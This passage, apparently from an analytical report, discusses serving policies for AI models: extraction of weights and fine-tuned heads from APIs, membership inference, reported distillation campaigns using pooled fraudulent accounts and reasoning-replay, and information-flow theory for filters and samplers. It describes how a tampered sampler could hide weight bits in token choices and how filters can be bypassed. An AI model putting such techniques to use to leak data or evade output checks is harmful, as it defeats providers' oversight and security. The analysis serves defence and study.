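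*PHLoRA* (2025) subtracts a known base from a fine-tuned model and compresses the difference into an adapter. This exposes the fine-tuning of any company that publishes merged weights built on an open model. *WARP* (2026) uses a model's weights to estimate the mix of data sources used in training. Its average error in each source's share was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small.

Such comparisons require the right base model. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* reports that the main released version of the OLMo 2 1B base model isn't the parent of the fine-tuned version, although it seems the obvious candidate. The difference between the two still had a plausible pattern, and only directly checking how similar their weights were showed that they were unrelated.

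### What queries to a hosted variant show

A provider that offers only hosted access releases the outputs of a model whose weights depend on both the base and the customer's data. In the two-weight example, the variant returns 3 + 0.2v² for an input of 1, which is 3.2 if v is 1 and 4.8 if v is 3. The customer can therefore find both weights without seeing the adapter. A serving policy that covers variants permits the release of more information than one that covers only the base.

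In general, suppose a provider trains all the weights for one small step of size η, to make text e more likely. Ignoring smaller terms, the log-probability of another text f then changes by:

η · ∇log P(f) · ∇log P(e)

Here ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to all the weights, and the expression multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and sums the results. A customer who compares the variant with the base learns how far the two texts depend on the same weights. (Subliminal learning relies on this kind of overlap.) Each comparison gives only one number about a model with billions of weights, which is far too little to recover them. A competitor could still learn something about what the base has learned to treat as related.

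A variant can also leak part of its base directly. The Mistral adapters of Horwitz and colleagues changed only attention layers, so every variant kept the base's last layer. Anyone who recovers that layer from one variant's log-probabilities has therefore recovered the base's last layer too. A provider that restricts log-probabilities on a base model therefore has to restrict them on the model's variants as well.

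The situation is different when the base is public and only the fine-tuning is secret. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, attacked text classifiers made of a public encoder, such as BERT, and a private last layer. The encoder turns a text into a vector y of n numbers, and the last layer computes one score per class:

z = My + b

The matrix M and the vector b are secret, but the attacker can run the public encoder to calculate y for any text. If y were a single number and the API returned scores of 5 for y = 1 and 9 for y = 3, the attacker would know that M is 2 and b is 3. If y has n numbers, n + 1 suitable texts are enough to find M and b. If the API returns log-probabilities instead of scores, the attacker can use the differences between classes, as in the earlier calculation from hidden states, to recover a layer that gives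 exactly the same probabilities.

The table shows results for BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 numbers, on two tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and judging how two sentences were logically related. Agreement measures how closely the copy matches the original.

| Task | Encoder | Original's accuracy | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Unchanged | 75% | 769 | 100% |
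| Positive or negative | Fine-tuned | 91% | 1,821 | 83% |
| Logical relation | Unchanged | 43% | 1,024 | 100% |
| Logical relation | Fine-tuned | 83% | 3,456 | 44% |

The perfect copies are less worrying because the original classifiers were poor. Random guessing would score 33% on the logical task, and the classifier with an unchanged encoder scored only 43%. Fine-tuning the encoder made the classifiers much better but made the attacker's vectors wrong, so the copies agreed with the originals less often. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues partly overcame this by first training a copy on the API's answers, then using the copy's encoder to solve for the last layer. With a moderate number of queries, this improved accuracy over training alone in 17 of 18 cases, by up to 3%.

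The attack also works with ordinary texts like those a real customer would send, so a provider that looks for strange queries would probably miss it.

Newer studies disagree about how much a public base helps an attacker. *Gecko* (2026) tested an image classifier with a public encoder and a private one-layer head. After 6,400 queries, a freely tuned copy reached 85.71% accuracy, while one that reused the whole public encoder reached 55.81%. The lower accuracy may reflect the attack method more than the safety of the design, since the attack tuned a copy instead of solving equations for the private layer.

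*VeilTune* (2026) found clearer leaks in protocols that try to keep an adapter secret while training it on a public base. These protocols disclose some intermediate values to the data owner, who could use them to build a copy. On three of the four tasks, copies agreed with the real adapter on at least 93.9% of inputs, only slightly better than the 92.2% a baseline model could reach. The gap was wider on the hardest task, where copies reached 82.9% to 93.0% and the baseline reached at most 72.4%. Hidden representations leaked more than logits did.

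Comparing a variant with its base can also reveal the customer's data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning lowers the loss much more on the training examples than on other text. If the average loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 on one sentence and only from 2.0 to 1.8 on a similar one, the first was probably in the training data. To run this test, an outsider needs the loss on text they choose. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) notes that OpenAI's API doesn't provide it. Fine-tuning jobs do report metrics, but these go to the customer, who already has the data.

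## Who may receive each output, and who decides?

Whether releasing an output does harm can depend on who receives it, as with fine-tuning losses. A release policy therefore has to specify who may receive each output and who may approve its release.

### Ownership labels

For the "who" dimension, Sabelfeld and Sands point to the decentralised label model, introduced by Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov. Each piece of data carries a label as a program processes it, and the label lists the data's owners and the readers each owner allows. People may read the data only if they are on every owner's list. Owners can add readers to their own lists but can't change anyone else's. Data computed from several sources carries the owners and lists of all of them. Jif, a compiler for an extended version of Java, checks these labels.

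One of Myers and Liskov's examples resembles a model server. Bob sends his financial records to a tax preparer's program, which fills in his tax form using a secret database. The finished form depends on both parties' secrets, so Bob can't read it until the preparer lifts its own restriction on it.

On a model server, the developer owns the weights. Suppose it lets a cloud partner host them, then fine-tunes them for a customer who allows only the developer to read the training data. Leaving the prompt aside, a reply from the variant has this label:

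{developer: developer, cloud partner; customer: customer, developer}

Only the developer is on both lists. The customer can't read replies from its own variant until the developer adds the customer to the first list, and the cloud partner can't read them until the customer adds the partner to the second. An outside evaluator would have to be on both lists.

| Output | Whose secrets it depends on | Who must approve a new reader |
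|---|---|---|
| Base model's reply, trace or log-probabilities | Developer's weights, caller's prompt | Developer and caller |
| Embedding | Developer's weights, caller's text | Developer and caller |
| Variant's reply | Developer's weights, customer's training data, caller's prompt | All three |
| Adapter or merged weights | Developer's weights, customer's training data | Developer and customer |
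| Evaluator's results | Developer's weights, evaluator's secret tests | Developer and evaluator |

The public owns none of these secrets, so it receives only what the owners choose to release. The cloud partner owns none of them either, but it runs the computers and could send out anything they compute, so the developer has to rely on the partner to apply the same rules. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI, after disrupting a copying campaign in 2026, still had to give partner-hosted deployments the same protections as its own products.

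A label records who may approve a release, but an attacker may still be able to influence what the owner releases. Robust declassification is stricter because it requires that an attacker who can influence a system learn no more than one who only watches it. An API that answers strangers' prompts can't meet this requirement.

### Four digits per account

Sabelfeld and Sands's shop, which gave away a credit card number four digits at a time, could instead limit each account to four digits in total. An attacker with four accounts would still get the whole number, because the limit applies to each account and the attacker can combine the digits. A label has the same weakness in practice, because it names a person or company while the server receives only an API key.

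Anthropic and OpenAI say that rivals pooled accounts against them throughout 2026. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that on February 23 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June 10 letter, reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

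Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extends the accusations to seven Chinese companies. It alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and saved some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.

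On September 30, OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, partly by replaying encrypted blocks, the technique covered earlier. The campaign began on July 1 and peaked on July 24 and 25, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests following an extraction pattern. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI traced related prompts to more than 15,000 users and stopped the activity by July 28. OpenAI attributed a core group to individuals associated with Moonshot but couldn't say whether everyone involved worked for the same actor. It also didn't claim that the attempts all succeeded.

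Dividing the reported requests by the reported accounts shows how little each account had to do.

| Accused | Accuser | Period | Requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several operators, some linked to Moonshot | OpenAI | July 24–25 | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 2 |
| Moonshot | Anthropic | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
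| Alibaba | Anthropic | April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba | Anthropic | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |

Some accounts must have sent more than the average. Even so, a programmer with a coding agent can easily send more than 26 requests in a day, so a limit strict enough to stop the first four campaigns would also stop ordinary customers.

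### How strong is the evidence?

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the company identified the February campaigns from internet addresses, request metadata and other traces of shared infrastructure, and other companies sometimes confirmed its findings. Outsiders can't check most of this. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for its claim about Moonshot.

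The US government has made similar accusations. According to ASIS International, a White House memo alleged that Chinese campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about six Chinese AI companies. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless on September 9.

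Moonshot had already denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. In *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, 李 (2026) quotes Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, attributing the model's improvement to original changes in architecture. The article also says that Dean Ball, an OpenAI official and a critic of K3, conceded that distillation could not account for the model's performance. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) also found researchers who saw no evidence for the distillation claims.

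These July statements predate the most detailed accusations, and they are about where K3's abilities came from. Moonshot could have designed an original model and still trained it partly on Claude's reasoning. Huang's denial also doesn't address the later claim that Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests.

### Linking the accounts

A provider has to work out which accounts belong together to catch a pooled campaign. Anthropic found accounts with identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing in the activity it attributes to DeepSeek. Operators can hide such patterns. Just Security describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

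One account can also serve several users. Anthropic found an account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, and some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Banning such an account affects everyone who uses it, including some who may only have wanted to use Claude. Campaigns can also spread across providers, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about them. Anthropic has asked Congress to make this sharing easier because it believes antitrust rules hinder it.

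The joint advisory recommends changing the responses to suspected distillers. A provider could apply antidistillation sampling only to those responses, so that its other customers don't lose accuracy. But a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why, whereas one whose request is blocked can at least complain.

On October 12, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by 90% to 99%. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts and kept its false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. One of the safeguards applies an ownership rule. Only the organisation that requested a reasoning trace from Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use it in later requests, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 %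 les attaques*.

Anthropic measured the reduction itself, on its own platform. It can count only the extraction it detects, and some distillers may have moved to other providers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold. A 99% cut can also leave a lot of extraction. 1% of the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba is 1.5 million, while the experiment with reconstructed traces described earlier used only 10,000 prompts. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's 99% figure counts reasoning tokens rather than exchanges.

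Blocking requests also affects honest customers. If the 0.1% limit on false positives applies to individual requests, a customer who sends a million could have up to 1,000 blocked by mistake. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attacks more expensive but could mean that an innocent customer is charged for a request blocked by mistake. Anthropic also gave up revenue. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of traffic.

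### Resold conversations

An API provider can check who sends a request, but a company that buys saved conversations never has to send one. Anthropic says SenseTime trained on Claude conversations bought from data vendors. The original users had reached Claude through other companies' apps or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. Even if Anthropic had verified every account holder, it would have learned nothing about the eventual buyer.

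Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of setting up a shell company to resell access to Claude and OpenAI's models and collect the conversations. It infers this purpose partly because the service offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since a reseller might specialise in foreign models that its customers can't easily buy elsewhere.

Callers own their prompts, so resale violates the callers' restrictions in the label as well as the developer's. Anthropic found names, email addresses, company data and working passwords in conversations that it says Chinese developers fed into Claude. The callers had never approved Anthropic as a reader.

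Jif can enforce a label inside a program, but not after text leaves the server. To guard against resale, the provider can at least limit what each conversation contains. Claude now returns summaries of its reasoning, which Anthropic expects will make stolen conversations less useful for training.

### Identity checks and trusted customers

A provider can make access depend on who the customer is. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity and ban accounts that fail to provide it. Such checks make new accounts slower and more expensive to create, but they don't help when an attacker uses someone else's account. In one case, criminals used a company's stolen AI key for about three weeks.

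Trusted customers may also serve people the provider knows nothing about. Anthropic describes a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions access to Claude through a service with zero data retention, which doesn't store customers' conversations. Legitimate customers use such services to protect confidential work, but without stored conversations the provider has little data in which to look for patterns. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days. This case involved biology, but a distiller could use the same route.

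Restricting one model can shift demand to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model. It says Fable's safeguards hindered Zhipu's staff, who then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered the protections weaker. Z.ai didn't immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's October accusations.

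The best evidence for restricted tiers is that Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the public. It may have missed some, but a small group of vetted customers is much easier to watch, and a banned customer can't return within hours under a new name. However, restricted tiers may also exclude independent researchers and small companies that have an honest use for a model but no institution to vouch for them.

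### Contracts and the law

Providers also rely on their terms of service, which commonly forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. Aishwarya Tiwari, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that these terms are currently the most direct legal tool in the United States. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and a developer who buys conversations from a reseller may never have accepted the provider's terms.

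Other laws also fit poorly. US copyright requires a human author, so Tiwari concludes that a model's answers have no protection. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access, but a paying customer with a valid key has authorisation. Trade secret law may protect the weights, but the answers are not secret.

The most promising precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which the defendants had a hacker scrape 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. The appeals court accepted that anyone could look up individual quotes, but reasoned that using a bot to collect far more than a person could might be improper. This reasoning applies to the problem in the credit card example, where information that is harmless in small pieces can be valuable as a whole. It may not extend to a distiller, because a model provider expressly invites its customers to send automated requests.

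Tiwari assumes that the distiller pays and uses valid accounts. If Anthropic's claims about stolen cards, stolen keys and false identities are correct, a provider would have a stronger legal case on unauthorized access and fraud, though it might struggle to enforce a judgment against a company in China.

Two bills in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the BLADE Act, target distillation by foreign companies. Neither covers an American company that copies another's model. Tiwari proposes a narrow law against large-scale copying through authorised access, with exceptions for research, interoperability testing and competitive benchmarking.

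### Is distillation legitimate?

China's Ministry of Commerce describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accuses Washington of a double standard. In Global Times' *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". None of these parties is neutral, because Global Times is a state-run newspaper, Anthropic later accused SenseTime too, and the American companies want to protect their revenue.

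The charge of a double standard has some merit. Anthropic trained its models on other people's writing and, as Fortune (2026) reports, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Music publishers are suing it over song lyrics, and Anthropic argues that its use of them is fair use. In the authors' case, the court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. If the same distinction applied to distillation, training on lawfully obtained outputs would be acceptable, and the remaining dispute would be about how the distiller obtained them.

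Anthropic accepts part of this. It calls distillation a legitimate method and objects to large, covert campaigns carried out without permission. But the need for permission is disputed, because a provider that forbids all competing models also forbids some work that benefits the public. For example, a university group that trains a small open model on a commercial model's answers may break the same terms as a large rival.

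Open models let researchers study and modify systems they could otherwise only query. According to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*, Huang says Moonshot publishes its core techniques and will continue to release open models. If restrictions on outputs slow this work, other developers will also have fewer new techniques and models to use.

The main argument for blocking distillation is that a copy can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and that nobody can recall an open model after release. Anthropic points to Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which a US government centre rated the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That rating doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from distillation, so it doesn't show how much blocking distillation would reduce the danger.

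Opening accounts with stolen cards, or passing customers' private data to another company without telling them, would be wrong even if distillation were legitimate.

### What outside evaluators need

Evaluators have a good claim to more access than the public has. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that an evaluator who can only send prompts will miss important faults. With access to the weights, an evaluator can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause harmful behaviour, instead of guessing. The evaluator can also inspect the model's internal activity, or fine-tune the model to find out whether it has lost a dangerous ability or merely learned not to show it.

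More limited access also helps evaluators. Log-probabilities can show an ability improving before the model starts getting answers right, and a full trace may contain a plan that the summary leaves out. An evaluator who sees only what the public sees mostly tests the model together with its safeguards, and learns less about what the model could do without them.

Every additional reader also adds a risk. An evaluator's staff could leak the material, or an attacker could steal it from the evaluator's computers. A leaked or stolen copy of the weights would cause both of the losses a provider fears. Smaller releases can also reveal weights when combined, since an evaluator with both hidden states and log-probabilities could calculate the last layer almost completely.

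Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give evaluators access without handing over the weights, such as running their analyses through a special API or letting them work in a secure facility. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedding evaluators reduces the need to send sensitive material outside the company, but makes them less independent of it.

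Under ownership labels, an evaluator could lose its independence from the developer. The developer can add the evaluator to its list of readers without letting the evaluator release anything. Because the evaluator's report depends on the weights, the label would require the developer's approval before publication, and the developer could block an embarrassing result.

To prevent this, the developer could agree in advance that the evaluator may publish certain kinds of results without further approval. The agreement could, for example, cover the number of successes in 100 attempts at a dangerous task but exclude hidden states and weights. That number has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits, far too little to help anyone recover the model. If the evaluator also wants to read customers' conversations, the developer can't approve that on its own, because the customers own their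 prompts.

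## Where in the serving system, and when, may release happen?

An agreement with an evaluator can name the reader and the kind of result, yet leave open which part of the server may send it and from what date. The "where" and "when" dimensions cover these gaps. Sabelfeld and Sands divide "where" into two kinds of locality:

- Level locality limits the routes information may take between security levels, such as from "weights" to "network".
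- Code locality limits release to particular places in the program's code.

### From weights to sampler to network

Secrecy rules are normally transitive. If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. This doesn't suit a model server, where the provider wants a policy like this:

- Weights to sampler: allowed.
- Sampler to network: allowed.
- Weights directly to network: never.

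Under a transitive rule, the two permissions would override the prohibition. Intransitive noninterference keeps all three lines in force, so information from the weights can reach the network only through the sampler. Here is one request to the toy model:

1. A prompt arrives from the network. Public information may always flow to a more secret level, so the server passes the prompt to the model.
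2. The model computes the logits 2, 1 and 0. They depend on the weights, so they stay at the weights level.
3. The server hands the logits to the sampler, which the policy allows.
4. The sampler draws the first token, which has a probability of 0.67, and sends it to the network, which the policy also allows.
5. The server adds the token to the text and returns to step 2.

Level locality restricts the route a release takes but not its contents. The policy blocks a monitoring tool at the weights level from sending the logits to an outside dashboard, because that route skips the sampler, but it allows the sampler itself to forward them. Code locality can narrow the sampler's permission to the one statement that sends the chosen token, but an engineer could still rewrite that statement to send something else.

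### Permitted values on unapproved paths

A policy on "what" has the opposite weakness. Sabelfeld and Sands's program with the unreachable declassification shows it in one line, where h is secret and l is public:

if true then l := h × h else l := declassify(h × h)

Delimited release accepts this program because the square of h is a permitted value and the definition ignores how that value reaches l. On a model server, the permitted value is the reply. If a bug sends the reply to the caller before the output filter has checked it, the server still satisfies the serving policy.

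Askarov and Sabelfeld use short programs to show how "what" and "where" policies can each fail. One program copies a secret to a public variable before declassifying it. A "what" policy allows this, which would be a serious mistake if the secret were for sale and the buyer hadn't paid yet. Another program should declassify only whether a guess matches a password, but it declassifies the password itself. A "where" policy allows this because the leak happens at the approved statement. A "where" policy that approves release at the sampler would likewise allow the sampler to send out the weight file.

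Under their combined rule, localized delimited release, public outputs may depend only on expressions that the program has already declassified. The rule rejects the one-line program because that program outputs the square before declassifying anything. However, it doesn't require the release to happen at the declassify statement. A program may save h, set h to zero, declassify h, restore its original value and then print it. Askarov and Sabelfeld allow this deliberately, since they want to prevent release before declassification but permit it at any point afterwards. A provider that wants every reply to pass through one exit needs a stricter rule, such as their gradual release policy, which rejects this program.

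### Checking both dimensions

Mantel and Reinhard (2007), in *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security*, write separate conditions for the two dimensions and then check them together. Their condition for "where", called WHERE, compares two runs that look the same to some observer at the start. Ordinary steps must keep the runs looking the same. A declassification step may make them look different only if three things hold:

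- The policy permits a flow from each source level to the destination.
- The observer is allowed to see the destination.
- The runs already differed at one of the source levels.

The condition in *Controlled declassification based on intransitive noninterference* (2004), by Mantel and Sands, violates monotonicity of release, the principle that marking another statement as a declassification can't make a secure program insecure. WHERE revises that condition and satisfies the principle.

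The "what" dimension was harder. Suppose the policy permits the release of h₁ + h₂, the sum of two secrets. A program that sets h₁ to zero releases nothing, and a program that publishes the sum releases only what the policy permits. But if the first program runs before the second, the published sum equals h₂. A model server could have a similar problem if a maintenance routine switched off most of the layers before the model answered. The reply would go out through the approved channel, but it would reveal much more about the remaining layers than a reply from the full model does.

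Mantel and Reinhard offer two conditions because no single condition handles this case well. WHAT1 rejects the program that sets h₁ to zero, even if nothing publishes the sum. This strictness lets a provider check each component separately and then combine them safely, but adding an escape hatch can make an acceptable program unacceptable. WHAT2 avoids that problem by accepting both programs, but two components that each pass may still leak when combined. WHAT1 seems the better fit for a model server, because different teams write the server's components and ordinary inference leaves the weights unchanged.

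Their type checker guarantees that any program it accepts satisfies all three conditions. It works on a small multithreaded language, which is useful because a server handles many requests at once and the timing of one thread can reveal what another is doing. The guarantee requires matching runs to proceed in lockstep, which Mantel and Reinhard admit is somewhat restrictive.

*A Formalization of Declassification with WHAT-and-WHERE-Security* provides computer-checked proofs for a later condition that restricts both what is released and where. In *A New Enforcement on Declassification with Reachability Analysis*, Sun, Tang and Chen (2011) pair a program with a copy of itself and search for a state in which the two produce different public outputs that no declassification accounts for. They found this more precise than type checking. But their method takes the list of permitted flows from the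 declassification statements in the program, so any engineer who adds a statement also extends the policy. A provider would do better to keep the list separate from the code, as Mantel and Reinhard do.

None of these tools could analyse a model's billions of weights one by one. They could more realistically treat the model as a single secret function and check the much smaller program around it.

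### Choosing the exit

The provider also has to choose which component to use as the exit. The table assumes that the exit works correctly and is the only way out.

| Position of the exit | What the provider must trust it to do | What it keeps from leaving directly |
|---|---|---|
| After the logits | Send the logits and nothing computed earlier | Weights and hidden states |
| After the sampler | Draw tokens honestly and discard the scores | Logits and log-probabilities as well |
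| After an output filter | Recognise forbidden text before sending it | Text that the filter rejects as well |

An exit after the logits is the easiest to check because its output is always a list of numbers of the same length. But it leaves the sampler outside the protected part of the system, so a bug in the sampler can expose the full list of logits, which is enough to attack the last layer.

Moving the exit behind the sampler prevents this, but the provider then has to trust the sampler. An attacker who tampered with the sampler could hide information in its choice of tokens. If it has two equally good tokens at each position, it can encode one bit per token while the text still reads normally. Leaking a billion 16-bit weights this way would take 16 billion tokens, or 32 million replies of 500 tokens, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit in one such reply. Callers can also still use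 the indirect methods described earlier, such as counting samples or applying logit bias.

An output filter can block output that the sampler can't recognise as a problem, such as a reply that repeats a hidden reasoning trace. It has to check the text before the caller receives it, which conflicts with streaming, where the server sends each token as soon as it is ready. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI added checks that detect and hold streamed output that might expose reasoning. Holding text back makes customers wait longer, but if the filter reacts too late, the server may already have sent most of the passage.

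The filter's decisions can also leak information. In one of Askarov and Sabelfeld's examples, a program declassifies a harmless value only if another secret is nonzero, so whether the output appears reveals something about that secret. Similarly, a refusal reveals to the caller something about the text the model would have sent.

A provider can limit this by giving less detail. van Delft and Bubel (2015), in *Dependency-Based Information Flow Analysis with Declassification in a Program Logic*, describe a program that decrypts a message and returns it only if two checks succeed. Their policy reveals whether both checks succeeded, but not the result of each one. If an output filter with two checks reports only that it blocked the reply, it is harder for an attacker to learn how to defeat the checks one at a time.

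Even a correctly placed filter may do nothing useful. Mantel and Reinhard's main example is an email system in which every message must pass through a malware filter before it reaches the reader. Their policy doesn't require the filter to withhold infected messages, so a filter that forwarded everything would comply. A provider can prove that no reply bypasses the filter, but it has to test separately how well the filter recognises bad replies.

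### Copies hosted by partners

When a cloud partner hosts the model, the same policy has to cover a second exit, because the weights are on the partner's machines and replies leave through the partner's sampler and network. If the developer's exit is after the sampler but the partner's is after the logits, callers who want logits will go to the partner. Callers can also combine answers from the two exits, since both copies have the same weights. The policy is therefore only as strict as its least strict exit, and sometimes weaker than either exit alone.

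A second exit also doesn't protect the weights from the partner, whose staff may be able to copy the weight file directly. The developer has to rely on contracts, access controls and secure hardware to guard against that.

Keeping protections consistent across hosts and model versions takes continuing work. OpenAI's protections for partner-hosted copies lagged behind those for its own products, and older models raise the same problem. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI is applying some of the protections it developed for GPT-6.2 Astra to GPT-6 Astra. Until it finishes, an attacker can choose the older model, just as a caller can choose the less strict host.

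None of the "where" conditions limits how often release happens. A provider could send a million replies through the approved exit and still meet them all, so it also needs a rule about time.

### Release limited by cost, chance or events

Sabelfeld and Sands identify three kinds of rule for "when".

**Complexity-based rules** require that an attacker can't learn the whole secret in time polynomial in its size. The server that answers only "are your weights exactly these?" satisfies such a rule, because each additional bit of weights doubles the number of possible guesses. The attack on OpenAI's last layers needs only a polynomial number of requests, so an API that allows this attack violates the rule, however much each request costs.

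A provider cares about time and money, which this kind of rule doesn't measure. For example, the label-only attack on the small six-layer networks took about 106 billion queries, which would take over three years at 1,000 queries per second but about four months at 10,000. A provider that relies on queries being slow and expensive therefore has to review its limits whenever it speeds up its servers or cuts prices.

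An optimisation can make a program violate a complexity-based policy without changing its output. Suppose a program counts up from zero until it reaches an n-bit secret, which can take 2ⁿ steps, and then prints the count. Because the result always equals the secret, an optimiser may replace the loop with code that prints the secret immediately. The two programs are either both secure or both insecure under a "what" policy, but under a complexity-based policy the original is secure and the optimised version is not.

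**Probabilistic rules** allow disclosure if it is rare enough. Sabelfeld and Sands class these as temporal, though they concede that this is arguable. If each attempt succeeds with probability ε and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

The acceptable success rate for an attack depends on what one success releases. OpenAI measured a 0.2% success rate for recovering reasoning from an earlier request. At that rate, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 347 attempts. This would be unacceptable if a single success released the weight file. The same rate helps a distiller much less, because collecting 10,000 traces would take about 5 million attempts.

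**Relative rules** tie release to another event. Van Delft and Bubel write each permission as a pair, with a condition for "when" and an expression for "what". One of their examples permits the release of two people's average salary if the caller has entered the right password. A model provider could write:

- (the customer has paid, the reply)
- (the model has retired, its hidden size)

Their definition evaluates the condition in the program's starting state. If a provider treated a server that runs for months as a single program, retiring a model partway through the run wouldn't permit any new release. For the retirement to take effect, the provider would have to treat each request as a new program, which also makes the policy easier to apply.

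### Release at retirement

Carlini and colleagues followed a relative rule when they published their attack. They gave hidden sizes only for retired models, reasoning that disclosing them would do no harm, and withheld the sizes of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models at OpenAI's request.

This was a sensible compromise. The published numbers let readers judge the attack. But withholding the others probably achieved little, because Finlayson and colleagues independently published their estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo in the same year. A rule that delays release binds only the people who agree to it, and anyone else could have measured the same number through the API.

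Knowing an old model's size may also reveal little about newer models. For example, OpenAI's babbage and babbage-002 have different hidden sizes despite their shared name.

Publishing all of a retired model's weights is a much larger release. It would let researchers study the model in detail after it has stopped earning money, but nobody could withdraw the weights if the model later proved dangerous. Publication could also endanger the developer's current models, depending on how the developer made them.

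If the developer trained the successor from new random weights, the old weights reveal almost nothing about the new ones, though they may still reveal design choices that the two models share. But if the developer continued training from the old weights, the successor's weights are θ + d, where θ is the old weights, now public, and d is the change. If d is small, anyone with θ has a close approximation of the secret model, just as anyone with a fine-tuned variant has an approximation of its base.

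The risk is greater still if the successor keeps the old output projection matrix, W. Suppose W is the column (2, 1, 0), and the successor's API returns log-probabilities of −0.41 and −1.41 for the first two tokens. Their difference, 1, must equal (2 − 1) × g, so the hidden state g is 1. If the hidden state has h numbers, a caller needs the log-probabilities of h + 1 suitable tokens to recover it. An exit after the logits would therefore release the hidden states too, although the table above lists them as protected. An API that returns only 20 log-probabilities per position remains much safer, since 19 differences can't determine thousands of unknown numbers.

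An attacker could also test inputs on the old model, because an input that fools it may fool a closely related successor. A distiller could start its student from the published weights, which would meet the main condition for subliminal learning.

"The model has retired" is too weak a condition for releasing its weights. A safer condition would require that no model descended from it is still in service, at the developer or at any partner. Sabelfeld and Sands describe policies by Chong and Myers that let data pass through a series of levels, with a condition for each step. Such a policy could release the weights gradually, for example to evaluators when the model retires and to the public when its last descendant does.

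### Why time favours the collector

A provider can tighten its policy at any time, but only for future outputs. Anyone who saved the log-probabilities of their own text before OpenAI withdrew that option in 2023 could still analyze them with any method invented later. Carlini and colleagues deleted all the data from their attack, but a provider can't expect an attacker to do the same.

Saved text is particularly useful to a distiller. By Anthropic's account, the DeepSeek campaign collected over 150,000 exchanges. Some were requests for Claude to grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning. Banning the accounts stopped their requests for new grades, but the grades already collected can help train any number of later models.

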